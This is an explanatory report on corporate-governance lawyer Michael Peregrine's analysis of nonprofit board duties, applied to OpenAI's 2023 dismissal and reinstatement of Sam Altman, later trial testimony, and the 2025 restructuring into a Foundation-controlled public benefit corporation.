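# Michael W. Peregrine on nonprofit boards, the OpenAI crisis and board oversight of AI

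## Who Michael Peregrine is and the law behind the argument

Michael W. Peregrine is an American lawyer who specialises in corporate governance, the law and practice of how boards run organisations. He has advised the boards of hospitals, universities and other nonprofits for more than four decades, many of them as a partner at the law firm McDermott in Chicago. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. Peregrine has since used the episode to explain what the law requires of directors, and has written more widely about how boards should supervise artificial intelligence (AI).

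His argument rests on legal rules much older than AI, which determine what a board is for, whom its directors must serve and who can sue the directors.

### Career and writings

Peregrine graduated from Northwestern University's law school in 1980. According to the biography McDermott published, his clients were mainly hospitals and health systems, colleges, disease charities and social service agencies, with some insurers, drug companies and financial institutions. Boards often called on him when directors had fallen out, when regulators challenged their decisions, or when they wanted a confidential internal investigation. By 2021 he had also advised on more than 125 mergers and other changes of control.

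Peregrine is no longer a McDermott partner. *Michael Peregrine*, a profile on the website of the consultancy SullivanCotter, describes him as a Fellow who advises the firm's corporate governance practice. SullivanCotter works with nonprofit and health care boards. He probably moved in late 2025 or 2026, since the 2026 edition of the directory Best Lawyers still lists him at McDermott Will & Schulte, the name his old firm took in a 2025 merger.

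His fullest treatment of directors' loyalties is a monograph, *Conflicts of Interest and the Non-Profit Board* (2021), now in its second edition from the Governance Institute, a membership organisation for hospital boards. He is a Senior Contributor to Forbes, and he founded and hosted McDermott's podcast *Governing Health*, according to the National Association of Corporate Directors' biography of him. He also co-wrote three papers on compliance that the inspector general of the US health department published jointly with an association of health lawyers. This account is based on Peregrine's signed articles, client alerts, talks and podcasts published outside Forbes. His Forbes columns were not consulted.

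### What a board does

State statutes generally give a corporation's board final authority over its affairs and let the board delegate daily management to executives. Peregrine (2017), in *The Difference Between Governance and Management*, compares two versions of this rule. The Illinois nonprofit statute says the corporation's affairs "shall be managed by or under the direction of the board of directors". The American Bar Association's model statute has similar wording and adds that the corporation's activities are "subject to the oversight of" the board. The rule covers both a small charity whose directors do the work themselves and a hospital system whose directors hire and supervise a chief executive, and the board keeps ultimate responsibility in both cases.

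In a large organisation, the board generally chooses and evaluates the chief executive, approves the strategy and the budget, and makes sure that there are working systems for compliance, risk and financial reporting. Management drafts the strategy and the budget, runs daily operations, and identifies and responds to risks. Directors are supposed to stay out of executives' tasks. Peregrine concedes that no clear line separates the two jobs and that in unsettled times the board and the executives may each seek more authority, which he thinks both will probably be right to do.

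He is more concerned about boards that depend on their chief executives. The bad habits he lists include relying on senior management for almost all information and letting it set the agenda for board meetings and choose the board's nominees and advisers. He traces the modern view of the board's role to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 federal law that followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and credits it with moving corporate direction "from the executive suite back to the board, where it belongs". But he does not want the two sides to be adversaries, and he says the board's responsibilities include building a good relationship with the chief executive and supporting sensible risk-taking.

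Peregrine also observes in the 2017 article that courts and regulators increasingly hold the boards of large, financially sophisticated nonprofits to essentially the same standards as public company boards. If he is right, the directors of a multibillion-dollar enterprise like OpenAI cannot use its charitable status to excuse amateur methods.

### Care, loyalty and mission

Directors are fiduciaries, which means they have a legal duty to use their powers for the organisation and its purpose, not for themselves. Lawyers divide this fiduciary duty into parts.

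The duty of care requires directors to be reasonably informed and attentive when making decisions. A board that gathers the material facts and questions them has usually met it, even if the decision turns out badly. In a January 2024 article on the OpenAI crisis, the law firm Foley & Lardner adds that Delaware courts look favourably on a board that has consulted competent, independent lawyers and financial advisers at length. Delaware matters here because OpenAI's founders incorporated the nonprofit there.

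The duty of loyalty is the duty to act in good faith and in the organisation's interest. Peregrine breaks the legal test into two steps. A court first asks whether the director honestly believed that the action served the organisation, and then whether a reasonable person in the same position *could* have believed the same. Because the test is "could" rather than "would", honest directors have considerable room for judgements that others would not share.

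Directors of a nonprofit must also serve its stated charitable purpose, which is normally set out in its articles of incorporation. This is often called the duty of obedience. Peregrine's monograph treats it as part of the duty of loyalty rather than as a third duty, but this makes little practical difference because the monograph takes a nonprofit's "best interests" to mean the fulfilment of its stated purpose.

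Judges used to treat charity directors as trustees of a charitable trust. This made them liable for simple negligence, while business directors were liable only for gross negligence. It also barred them from all business dealings with their own organisation, however fair the terms. That approach lost support because it cut charities off from people who wanted to help them and had something useful to sell. Today most states allow such a dealing if the director discloses the interest, a majority of the disinterested directors approves, and the evidence shows that the terms are fair. Peregrine's phrase for the modern attitude is "conflicts happen". Trouble arises when a director hides a conflict or the board fails to deal with it.

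### Whom charity directors serve, and who can hold them to it

Charity law and business law have grown close in the standards of conduct they set for directors. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that courts should measure the duties of nonprofit directors by the standards they had developed for business corporations. The main difference is that a business corporation's directors owe their duties to the corporation and, ultimately, to its stockholders as a group, while a charity has no stockholders and its directors owe their duties to its purpose.

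Peregrine writes that directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes rather than to the charity itself. Directors may therefore sometimes have to harm the organisation, or even end it, to advance those purposes. For example, a foundation set up to fight one disease might properly give its whole endowment to a better-placed research institute and close. Peregrine draws this principle from a 2020 draft restatement of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practitioners. Restatements guide courts without binding them, and this one was still a draft when he relied on it, so the principle has respectable backing but does not settle how a court would rule in a hard case.

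The other difference is who enforces directors' duties. Stockholders who think directors have betrayed them can vote the directors out or, in many cases, sue on the corporation's behalf. The patients of a charitable hospital can generally do neither. Enforcement falls to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. The National Law Review, introducing a podcast Peregrine made with the head of New York's charities bureau, says the attorney general has "primary jurisdiction" over how nonprofit directors carry out their duties. Most attorneys general can pursue directors who breach those duties and can also seek to dissolve the organisation, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

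Most of the other ways to hold a charity's directors accountable are narrow. Many states let a nonprofit's own directors sue on its behalf in certain circumstances, and the Internal Revenue Service can revoke a charity's tax exemption. Courts tend to punish disloyalty more heavily than carelessness, for instance by making a director repay the profits of self-dealing. But few people can sue a charity's directors, and a member of the public who believes they have failed in their duties can often do little more than write to the attorney general. Opponents of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did this in *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former employees to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

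### How OpenAI was built, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. Its founders said they wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (statement reprinted in Conn 2015, *OpenAI Announced*). It was a Section 501(c)(3) organisation, a US charity exempt from federal income tax because it operates for charitable or similar purposes. Its stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

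Donations could not pay for that. Fortune (2019) reported that the nonprofit was at a disadvantage against corporate laboratories, many of which did not pay market rates for server time because their parent companies had cloud computing businesses. Elon Musk, the largest early donor, had cut back his commitment and left the board in early 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, to raise outside capital.

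The announcement, *OpenAI LP* (2019), explains the design. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners put in money and have little say in management. The nonprofit was the general partner. Investors and employees were limited partners who accepted a cap on their returns, hence the name "capped-profit". The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

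Investors and employees also signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to its charter came first, even if they lost their entire stake as a result. The charter is a short statement of principles in which OpenAI says its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity.

The nonprofit's board controlled the whole structure. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time, and only members without a stake could vote on matters, including payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. This voting rule closely resembles the modern treatment of conflicts that Peregrine's monograph describes, in which the disinterested directors decide.

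Microsoft supplied most of the money. It pledged $1 billion and cloud computing services in 2019, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. It invested another $10 billion within a few months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. By the autumn of 2023, OpenAI was preparing a sale of employees' shares that would have valued it at $86 billion. Yet Microsoft had no seat on the board and, as Confino (2023) reported in Fortune, could not tell OpenAI what to do. According to Foley & Lardner, the board then had six directors, including Altman and two other OpenAI executives, and none represented investors.

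Legal scholars interpret this differently. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, see a structure meant to let charitable purposes drive the entire enterprise, but they think the protection it offers depends on how board members exercise their fiduciary duties. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, find a conflict built into both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic: each takes money from investors who want profit, then lets "self-appointed individuals" decide how much of that profit to give up for the mission. The two readings are compatible, since in both, much depends on the judgement of a few directors.

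### Ordinary law for an unusual company

Much of this would have looked familiar to someone with Peregrine's background. A large American hospital system is often a charity with a very big business inside it, and its directors worry constantly about money while answering to an attorney general for the mission. Peregrine also first presented AI to his readers as a hospital issue. McDermott's list *Peregrine Publications* includes an article on board oversight of AI from April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared, along with articles on executive pay, antitrust and mergers.

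He applied the same approach to OpenAI. In January 2024 Peregrine, his McDermott colleague Robert Louthian and Charles Elson, a corporate governance scholar retired from the University of Delaware, published *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog. They present the case as a lesson for boards in every industry, for-profit or nonprofit, and propose no special body of law for companies that build AI. The chief executive of an AI company is the board's delegate, as at any other company, and the directors of a charity that owns an AI company are still bound by its charitable purpose.

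This approach is attractive because the rules already exist, as do officials who can enforce them, though it has limits. A hospital board can count infections and deaths and compare its results with those of other hospitals, but OpenAI's directors had to serve a purpose that Peregrine, Louthian and Elson themselves call "seemingly amorphous". Fiduciary law is more useful for judging how a board reached a decision than for determining whether a particular AI system is safe to release. Not all practitioners accept that the old rules extend as far as OpenAI's charter. Foley & Lardner "have [their] doubts" about whether directors may put the interests of all humanity first to the exclusion of the for-profit subsidiary's investors and employees.

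## The November 2023 crisis: who governs, the board or the chief executive

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday. During those days most of the staff and the largest investor sided with Altman. But the nonprofit's directors never lost their legal authority to choose the chief executive, and Peregrine's lessons start from that authority.

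### From dismissal to return

Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board, which he chaired. As Fortune (2023) reported, the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Brockman quit in protest, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

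That weekend the remaining directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The talks soon ended because Anthropic saw practical obstacles. MacLellan (2023) reports in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* that by Monday 20 November Microsoft had announced that it would hire Altman, and hundreds of employees had signed a letter asking the board to resign. Microsoft also offered jobs to other OpenAI staff. Sutskever changed sides and signed a letter supporting Altman's reinstatement.

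The board agreed to rehire Altman on 21 November. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* contains messages to staff in which Altman and Taylor promised an independent review and announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee.

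### The board's authority over its chief executive

In their January 2024 article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Peregrine, Robert Louthian and Charles Elson jointly draw eight lessons from the crisis. Five are about who governs, and the other three are about AI risk (Four), charitable status (Six) and the nonprofit's mission (Seven). The article appeared before the independent review ended and long before anyone testified, so the later evidence is a fair test of its lessons.

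Lesson One restates the ordinary rule that the chief executive is the board's delegate, not an all-powerful leader whom the board merely advises.

This has held up well as a statement of law. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as a paid expert on nonprofit governance. Piedmont Exedra reported that Schizer told the jury a nonprofit's board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

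In practice the board's power was more fragile. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of sworn testimony from October 2025, Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. That changed when several directors left in quick succession and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". Sutskever also recalled discussing with Altman, in about October 2023, whether Toner should leave the board. She had just published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. A board can use its authority over a chief executive only while enough directors are independent, and the chief executive may influence who they are. In his 2017 article, Peregrine had warned against letting executives choose the board's nominees. At the trial, jurors saw texts in which Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella,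 discussed new directors, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

Under Lesson Two, the board must monitor the chief executive "no matter how valuable he or she is", and serious concerns about candour could justify dismissal. Candour matters partly because outside directors learn most of what they know about a large company from its executives, and they can hardly supervise it if they cannot believe the chief executive. McCauley testified to this problem: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

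Other witnesses described similar behaviour. Toner cited "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Murati said that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had expressed "extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any real communication with the board. Altman replied that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

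Some of these witnesses had reasons to favour one side. Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him, and Murati has founded her own AI company. Sutskever's evidence is harder to discount, because he criticised Altman while holding a stake in OpenAI that he put at about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Together, the testimony makes it likely that the directors were genuinely concerned about candour, though it does not prove each allegation. The jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but Musk's claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the verdict did not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

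### The WilmerHale review and the board's homework

Taylor and Summers oversaw the promised review and hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings and announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

WilmerHale found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, and that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons. The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. The board had acted "within its broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the review also found the board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI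 board of directors* (2024).

These findings fit Lesson Two closely. Peregrine, Louthian and Elson wrote that a lack of candour *could* be grounds for termination, and WilmerHale likewise concluded that the directors were free to dismiss Altman but not obliged to.

WilmerHale's findings on process were less favorable to the board. It found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without advance notice to key stakeholders, a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. These findings matter because the duty of care mostly concerns how directors inform themselves. Lesson Three also begins with the quality of a board's decision-making, which the article treats as especially important when a board hires or dismisses a chief executive.

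Sutskever's deposition shows that some of the accusations against Altman were poorly checked. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. The memo also alleged that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never checked it with Lightcap. He also didn't speak to several other people the memo named, because "it didn't occur to me". He could not recall the directors discussing whether to interview them. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters".

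His account covers only what he did and remembers, so the other directors may have checked more. Murati's later sworn testimony supported the memo's central complaint. Most likely, the board had good reason to worry but did too little to establish the facts before acting.

The directors did have a reason for secrecy. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions of his conduct, he would "find a way to make them disappear". A board that suspects its chief executive of manipulation cannot always investigate openly, but it can hire outside lawyers to conduct a confidential inquiry, as boards often hired Peregrine to do. Such an inquiry would have taken longer and might have leaked, but it would have given the directors a firmer basis for their decision and something to show the staff afterwards.

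The public has to take the review's conclusion that Altman's conduct did not require removal largely on trust. OpenAI's summary does not describe the conduct that destroyed the directors' trust. Peregrine and his co-authors had hoped to learn more if the report became public, but WilmerHale apparently never wrote one, according to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation. Taylor and Summers had also joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, though Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

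### Pressure or new evidence?

Lesson Three is that boards should have the courage to reverse a decision if it was based on mistaken impressions or inaccurate data, or if exculpatory information comes to light. But boards that reverse a decision mainly because of external pressure will almost always lose credibility.

At first sight, OpenAI's board gave in, because the settlement put Altman's reinstatement before the investigation. Nobody had cleared him by 21 November, and WilmerHale began work more than two weeks after the decision to rehire him.

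However, the directors also learned from the threat of mass resignation that they had misjudged the effects of the dismissal. WilmerHale found that they had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". Lesson Three allows a board to correct mistaken impressions like these, though they were about the consequences of dismissing Altman and not about his honesty.

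The difference matters because a charity's directors must serve its purpose. If most of the people who can pursue that purpose are about to leave for Microsoft, a dismissal that seemed to serve it on Friday may no longer do so by Tuesday. OpenAI's executives made this argument to the board, saying that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be true, but thought the answer in November 2023 was "definitely 'No'". He testified that he reversed himself because otherwise "the company would be destroyed", according to the business news site CTech.

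Murati's position separates the two issues most clearly. She believed that Altman had at times deceived her and others, yet she wanted him to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". The revolt was evidence about whether OpenAI could survive without Altman, not about whether he had been candid. A board that changes course to keep the company alive should say so plainly and keep investigating the original complaint. OpenAI's settlement partly did this by keeping Altman off the board for a time and promising a review.

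This defence of the reversal treats a credible threat as new evidence. But then any group able to wreck an organisation can supply the evidence for its own demands, and the warning in Lesson Three becomes much weaker. Peregrine, Louthian and Elson address that danger in Lesson Five. They argue that if people think the staff revolt influenced Altman's reinstatement, it could embolden employees elsewhere to defy unpopular board decisions, which they compare to "informal unionization without the actual union".

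Directors deciding whether to yield therefore have to weigh both the harm a walkout would do and the harm yielding would do to their future authority. The loss of authority was serious at OpenAI because its nonprofit structure relied on directors who could overrule commercial interests. The reversal was probably defensible as a judgement about how to save the mission, but it also showed everyone involved that the board might be unable to enforce a dismissal. Lesson Three treats mistaken impressions and outside pressure as separate reasons for a reversal, but at OpenAI both came from the same staff letter.

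It is less clear how far the precedent reaches beyond OpenAI. OpenAI's employees had scarce skills, a standing job offer from Microsoft and a planned share sale that would have let them cash out some of their holdings. Few hospital or university employees could move together to a rich competitor within days. The article presents imitation as a possibility but gives no example.

The directors also made the revolt more likely by explaining so little. Murati pressed them for a fuller justification. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers about their reasons, and Altman said they offered little beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026). McCauley and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Employees who heard mainly one side may have been reacting to the board's silence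 as much as to its decision.

### Did people understand the structure?

Lesson Eight is that everyone involved should understand an organisation's legal form, and who has authority under it, before the organisation is set up. Peregrine and his co-authors infer from the crisis that several groups at OpenAI did not fully understand the nonprofit board's power.

The evidence for this is mixed. Nadella testified that a director should have contacted him before the dismissal because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", although the board had no obligation to contact him. But he does not seem to have misunderstood who was in charge. Glass Lewis' *OpenAI and the Value of Governance* (2023) quotes him acknowledging that Microsoft had no relationship with the nonprofit board that governed the for-profit company. Better knowledge of the structure would not have stopped Microsoft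 from offering jobs to OpenAI's staff.

INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call* puts more blame on the structure, describing a board "set up to fail". It argues that the independent directors had signed up to oversee a simple nonprofit and ended up with a for-profit business inside it, without a separate mission or board for each. This was true of McCauley, who joined in November 2018, four months before OpenAI created its for-profit arm. The article proposes that the subsidiary should have had its own mission and board, perhaps with some shared members. That goes well beyond Lesson Eight, which advises founders to understand the structure they choose but does not say whether OpenAI's was a good one.

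### Judgements of the board

Most early critics focused on how the board had acted. The governance experts MacLellan interviewed objected that the board was small and inexperienced, had left its own chair out of the decision, announced the news on a Friday afternoon and had not told investors. Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on corporate votes, thought the directors' expertise was too narrowly focused on technology risk and that the directors seemed "oblivious" to what motivated employees and investors. At the trial, Nadella called the episode "amateur city".

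Ann Skeet, who directs leadership ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, defended the decision in *OpenAI's board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice* (Skeet, 2023). She argues that a nonprofit board has a special duty to see that the mission is fulfilled, and has cause to act if it believes the chief executive is failing to fulfill it. She also takes Altman's work on two other start-ups as a sign that OpenAI was not his absolute priority. But she concedes that the board was dysfunctional, and she thinks Toner should have resigned before publishing an article critical of the company.

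Skeet wrote ten days after the dismissal, when the directors had not explained how Altman had misled them. She speculated that they might have feared OpenAI was close to AGI and about to develop it in a way that did not benefit humanity. WilmerHale found that neither safety nor the pace of development prompted the decision, which weakens that part of her case. The later testimony about candour supports her conclusion better than the evidence she had at the time.

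Skeet's disagreement with the critics is also smaller than it looks. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management scholar at Santa Clara University whom MacLellan interviewed, thought the board may have made the right call but undermined its own goals by carrying it out badly. Glass Lewis also accepted that it could be argued the directors had done their duty to the mission. The testimony supports the critics' objections to the process, as well as Skeet's view that the directors' concerns were serious. It cannot fully vindicate the decision, because the directors did not hear Altman's answer and so could not know how much of the case against him would hold up.

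The replacement board was criticized too. In *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*, MacLellan (2023) reported complaints that it was too small, all male and short of expertise in AI. Patricia Lenkov, who recruits directors, said the new board must communicate "unequivocal support" for Altman to restore stability and should also plan for his succession. Her call for unequivocal support is hard to reconcile with Lesson Two, since the new directors had not yet investigated why their predecessors had stopped trusting him. In March 2024 OpenAI added Altman and three other directors to the board, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, told the jury she had worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

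## What a nonprofit board owes its mission when it controls an AI company

OpenAI's directors were answerable to a charitable purpose both when they dismissed Altman and when they took him back. Lessons Six and Seven of the January 2024 article by Peregrine, Robert Louthian and Charles Elson discuss what a board owes such a purpose when it owns a large AI business. OpenAI has since restructured, which is a harder test of these two lessons than the crisis was.

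### Showing that a decision serves the charity

A Section 501(c)(3) organisation must operate exclusively for charitable purposes, and Lesson Six treats good governance as part of the proof that it does. OpenAI's founding ideas overlapped with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and its 2019 structure capped investors' profits. Peregrine, Louthian and Elson warn that neither necessarily amounts to operating exclusively for charity. Even with the cap, an investor who could earn 100 times the original stake had good reason to want fast commercial growth.

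The board therefore has to make the case with each decision. Under Lesson Six of the CLS Blue Sky Blog article, decisions about a subsidiary must "thoughtfully and formally reflect" how they support the charity's purposes, not just the potential financial return. In practice, the board probably has to record the charitable reason in a resolution or minute. An attorney general can check that record years later, and directors who have to write it must find a charitable reason before they vote.

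Under Lesson Six, a charity may also own a company purely as an investment, but this is harder to justify when the subsidiary was once the charity's exclusive activity. The article does not explain why, but the likely reason is that a university can sell its shares and keep teaching, while a nonprofit OpenAI that treated its AI business as an investment would have given up most of the work it existed to do. Donors had given $130.5 million for that work, according to Not for Private Gain.

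Lesson Seven is that directors owe a duty to the mission even when it is vague, and must be disciplined in serving it. The authors think this matters most when the charity controls a for-profit company with greater economic weight than its own. A purpose like "benefit humanity" can justify almost anything: releasing a model to give people a useful tool, delaying it to avoid harm, or selling more of it to pay for research. A charity differs from its commercial rivals in its enforceable duty to put the purpose first, not in the wording of that purpose. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's mission "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", which is hardly narrower than OpenAI's.

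### Could destroying the company serve the mission?

Peregrine leaves open whether destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission, and invites more discussion. If directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes rather than to the charity itself, as he holds, then destroying the company must sometimes be consistent with the mission. OpenAI's stated purpose does not require OpenAI to build AGI itself.

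In its charter, OpenAI promises that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This resembles a disease foundation handing its endowment to a better-placed institute.

A collapse is different because if the staff had left for Microsoft in November 2023, much of OpenAI's expertise would have passed to a company with no duty to the charity's purpose. The nonprofit would have lost its influence over how Microsoft used that expertise. The merger with Anthropic that the directors briefly discussed was closer to what the charter describes. So a board willing to end the company needs evidence about where the company's people and technology will go. Without that evidence, directors who say the mission permits ending the company are making a legal claim without having judged the facts.

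### A vote to delay a model

Suppose a company expects a new model to bring in $500 million a month. Its testers cannot rule out that the model would help criminals break into hospital computer systems, and they ask for three more months, which would cost $1.5 billion in sales. Management wants to release it now, and the directors must vote.

If the company is a charity, its directors have to ask which choice better serves its purpose. The $1.5 billion matters only as far as it would help the mission, for instance by paying for safety research or keeping the charity ahead of less careful competitors. The directors could vote for release on such grounds. But if revenue were the only reason recorded in the minutes, the decision would fail Lesson Six, and an attorney general could ask whether the directors had breached their duties.

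The directors of an ordinary business corporation may delay the model too. An attack on a hospital could bring lawsuits and drive away customers, and courts seldom second-guess directors who are informed, have no conflict of interest, and conclude that waiting is better for the company in the long run. The directors' decision would be much harder to defend if they accepted that the delay would leave stockholders worse off overall and chose it anyway to protect strangers.

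A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside stockholders' interests. Under Delaware law, they must also consider the people affected by the company's conduct. They can openly accept a loss to protect hospitals, but they can also release the model, because a duty to balance interests rarely requires one particular decision. According to the open letter, only stockholders could sue over how directors balance these interests, and most stockholders would want them to give more weight to profit.

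Any of these boards could lawfully vote for the delay. The company's legal form mainly affects which reasons the directors may rely on and who can challenge a vote for release.

### The law on converting charitable assets

A charity cannot simply turn itself into a business and hand its assets to investors. McDermott's *Regulating Nonprofit Health Care*, which summarizes a discussion with state charity officials, notes that New York requires fair consideration for any sale of charitable assets. It also warns of "mission drift", which occurs when a change of purpose conflicts with donors' intent. Delaware case law quoted in the open letter goes further, holding that a charity has no legal power to take an action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to its goals.

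In OpenAI's case, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents "all of humanity" as the beneficiaries, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She opened the review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent financial adviser. She wanted the mission to come first, the nonprofit to keep control, and the terms to be fair to the nonprofit in both money and access to OpenAI's technology.

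Fair value was unusually hard to determine. An appraiser can value a hospital using its earnings and the prices of similar hospitals, but OpenAI's nonprofit owned the right to all profits above the investors' caps, which might be worth nothing if the company did moderately well and an enormous sum if it built AGI. The open letter argued that money was the wrong measure anyway, because no payment would advance the nonprofit's purpose as much as control of a leading AI company.

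### From the December 2024 plan to October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation "run and control" its business while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. This would have turned the charity's former core activity into an investment, the situation Lesson Six describes as difficult.

The open letter of April 2025 asked the attorneys general to stop the plan. According to Lawfare, OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and said it had made the decision after talks with both attorneys general. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman conceded raising money would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company".

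Nonprofit control alone did not ensure that the new company would put the mission first. The old for-profit company's operating agreement put the mission above everything else, but Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the open letter, pointed out later that month that the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) would have no such duty by default. The attorneys general partly addressed this problem before the restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The table is based on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

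| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of management | A minority shareholder's rights | Appoints and can remove directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion (9–19%) | 26% (about $130 billion), plus a warrant |
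| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | Only through the powers above |

The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. When the deal closed, Microsoft held roughly 27% and current and former employees and other investors held 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The deal replaced the profit caps with a warrant that entitles the Foundation to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

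It is uncertain whether the Foundation got fair value, because OpenAI has not published the details of the old caps or the full terms of the warrant. Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* (2026) notes that the Foundation's share is far below the shares nonprofits received in some earlier conversions, and calls for an explanation. The warrant also rewards rapid growth, and Not For Private Gain fears this could bias the Foundation against caution.

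The attorneys general attached 20 conditions. The most important, the mission-first rule, requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the PBC's board, and within a year a second Foundation director also had to be off that board. OpenAI must also publish yearly reports on its progress towards the mission and give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of certain major changes.

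In the hypothetical vote, OpenAI's directors would therefore have to decide on the hospital risk as a charity's directors would, disregarding any gain to investors from the $1.5 billion. On pricing or lobbying, they would balance interests again. Which standard applies depends largely on what counts as "safety and security", which OpenAI has not publicly defined.

### The 2024 lessons and the new structure

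Peregrine does not appear to have published anything about the restructuring outside Forbes. Applying the 2024 lessons to it is therefore this report's analysis, and he might not agree with the result.

Lesson Six's formal record fits the new structure well, because a rule about which reasons directors may consider is hard to enforce unless they write their reasons down. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require something more specific, records made at the time showing that the committee had considered only the mission in important safety decisions.

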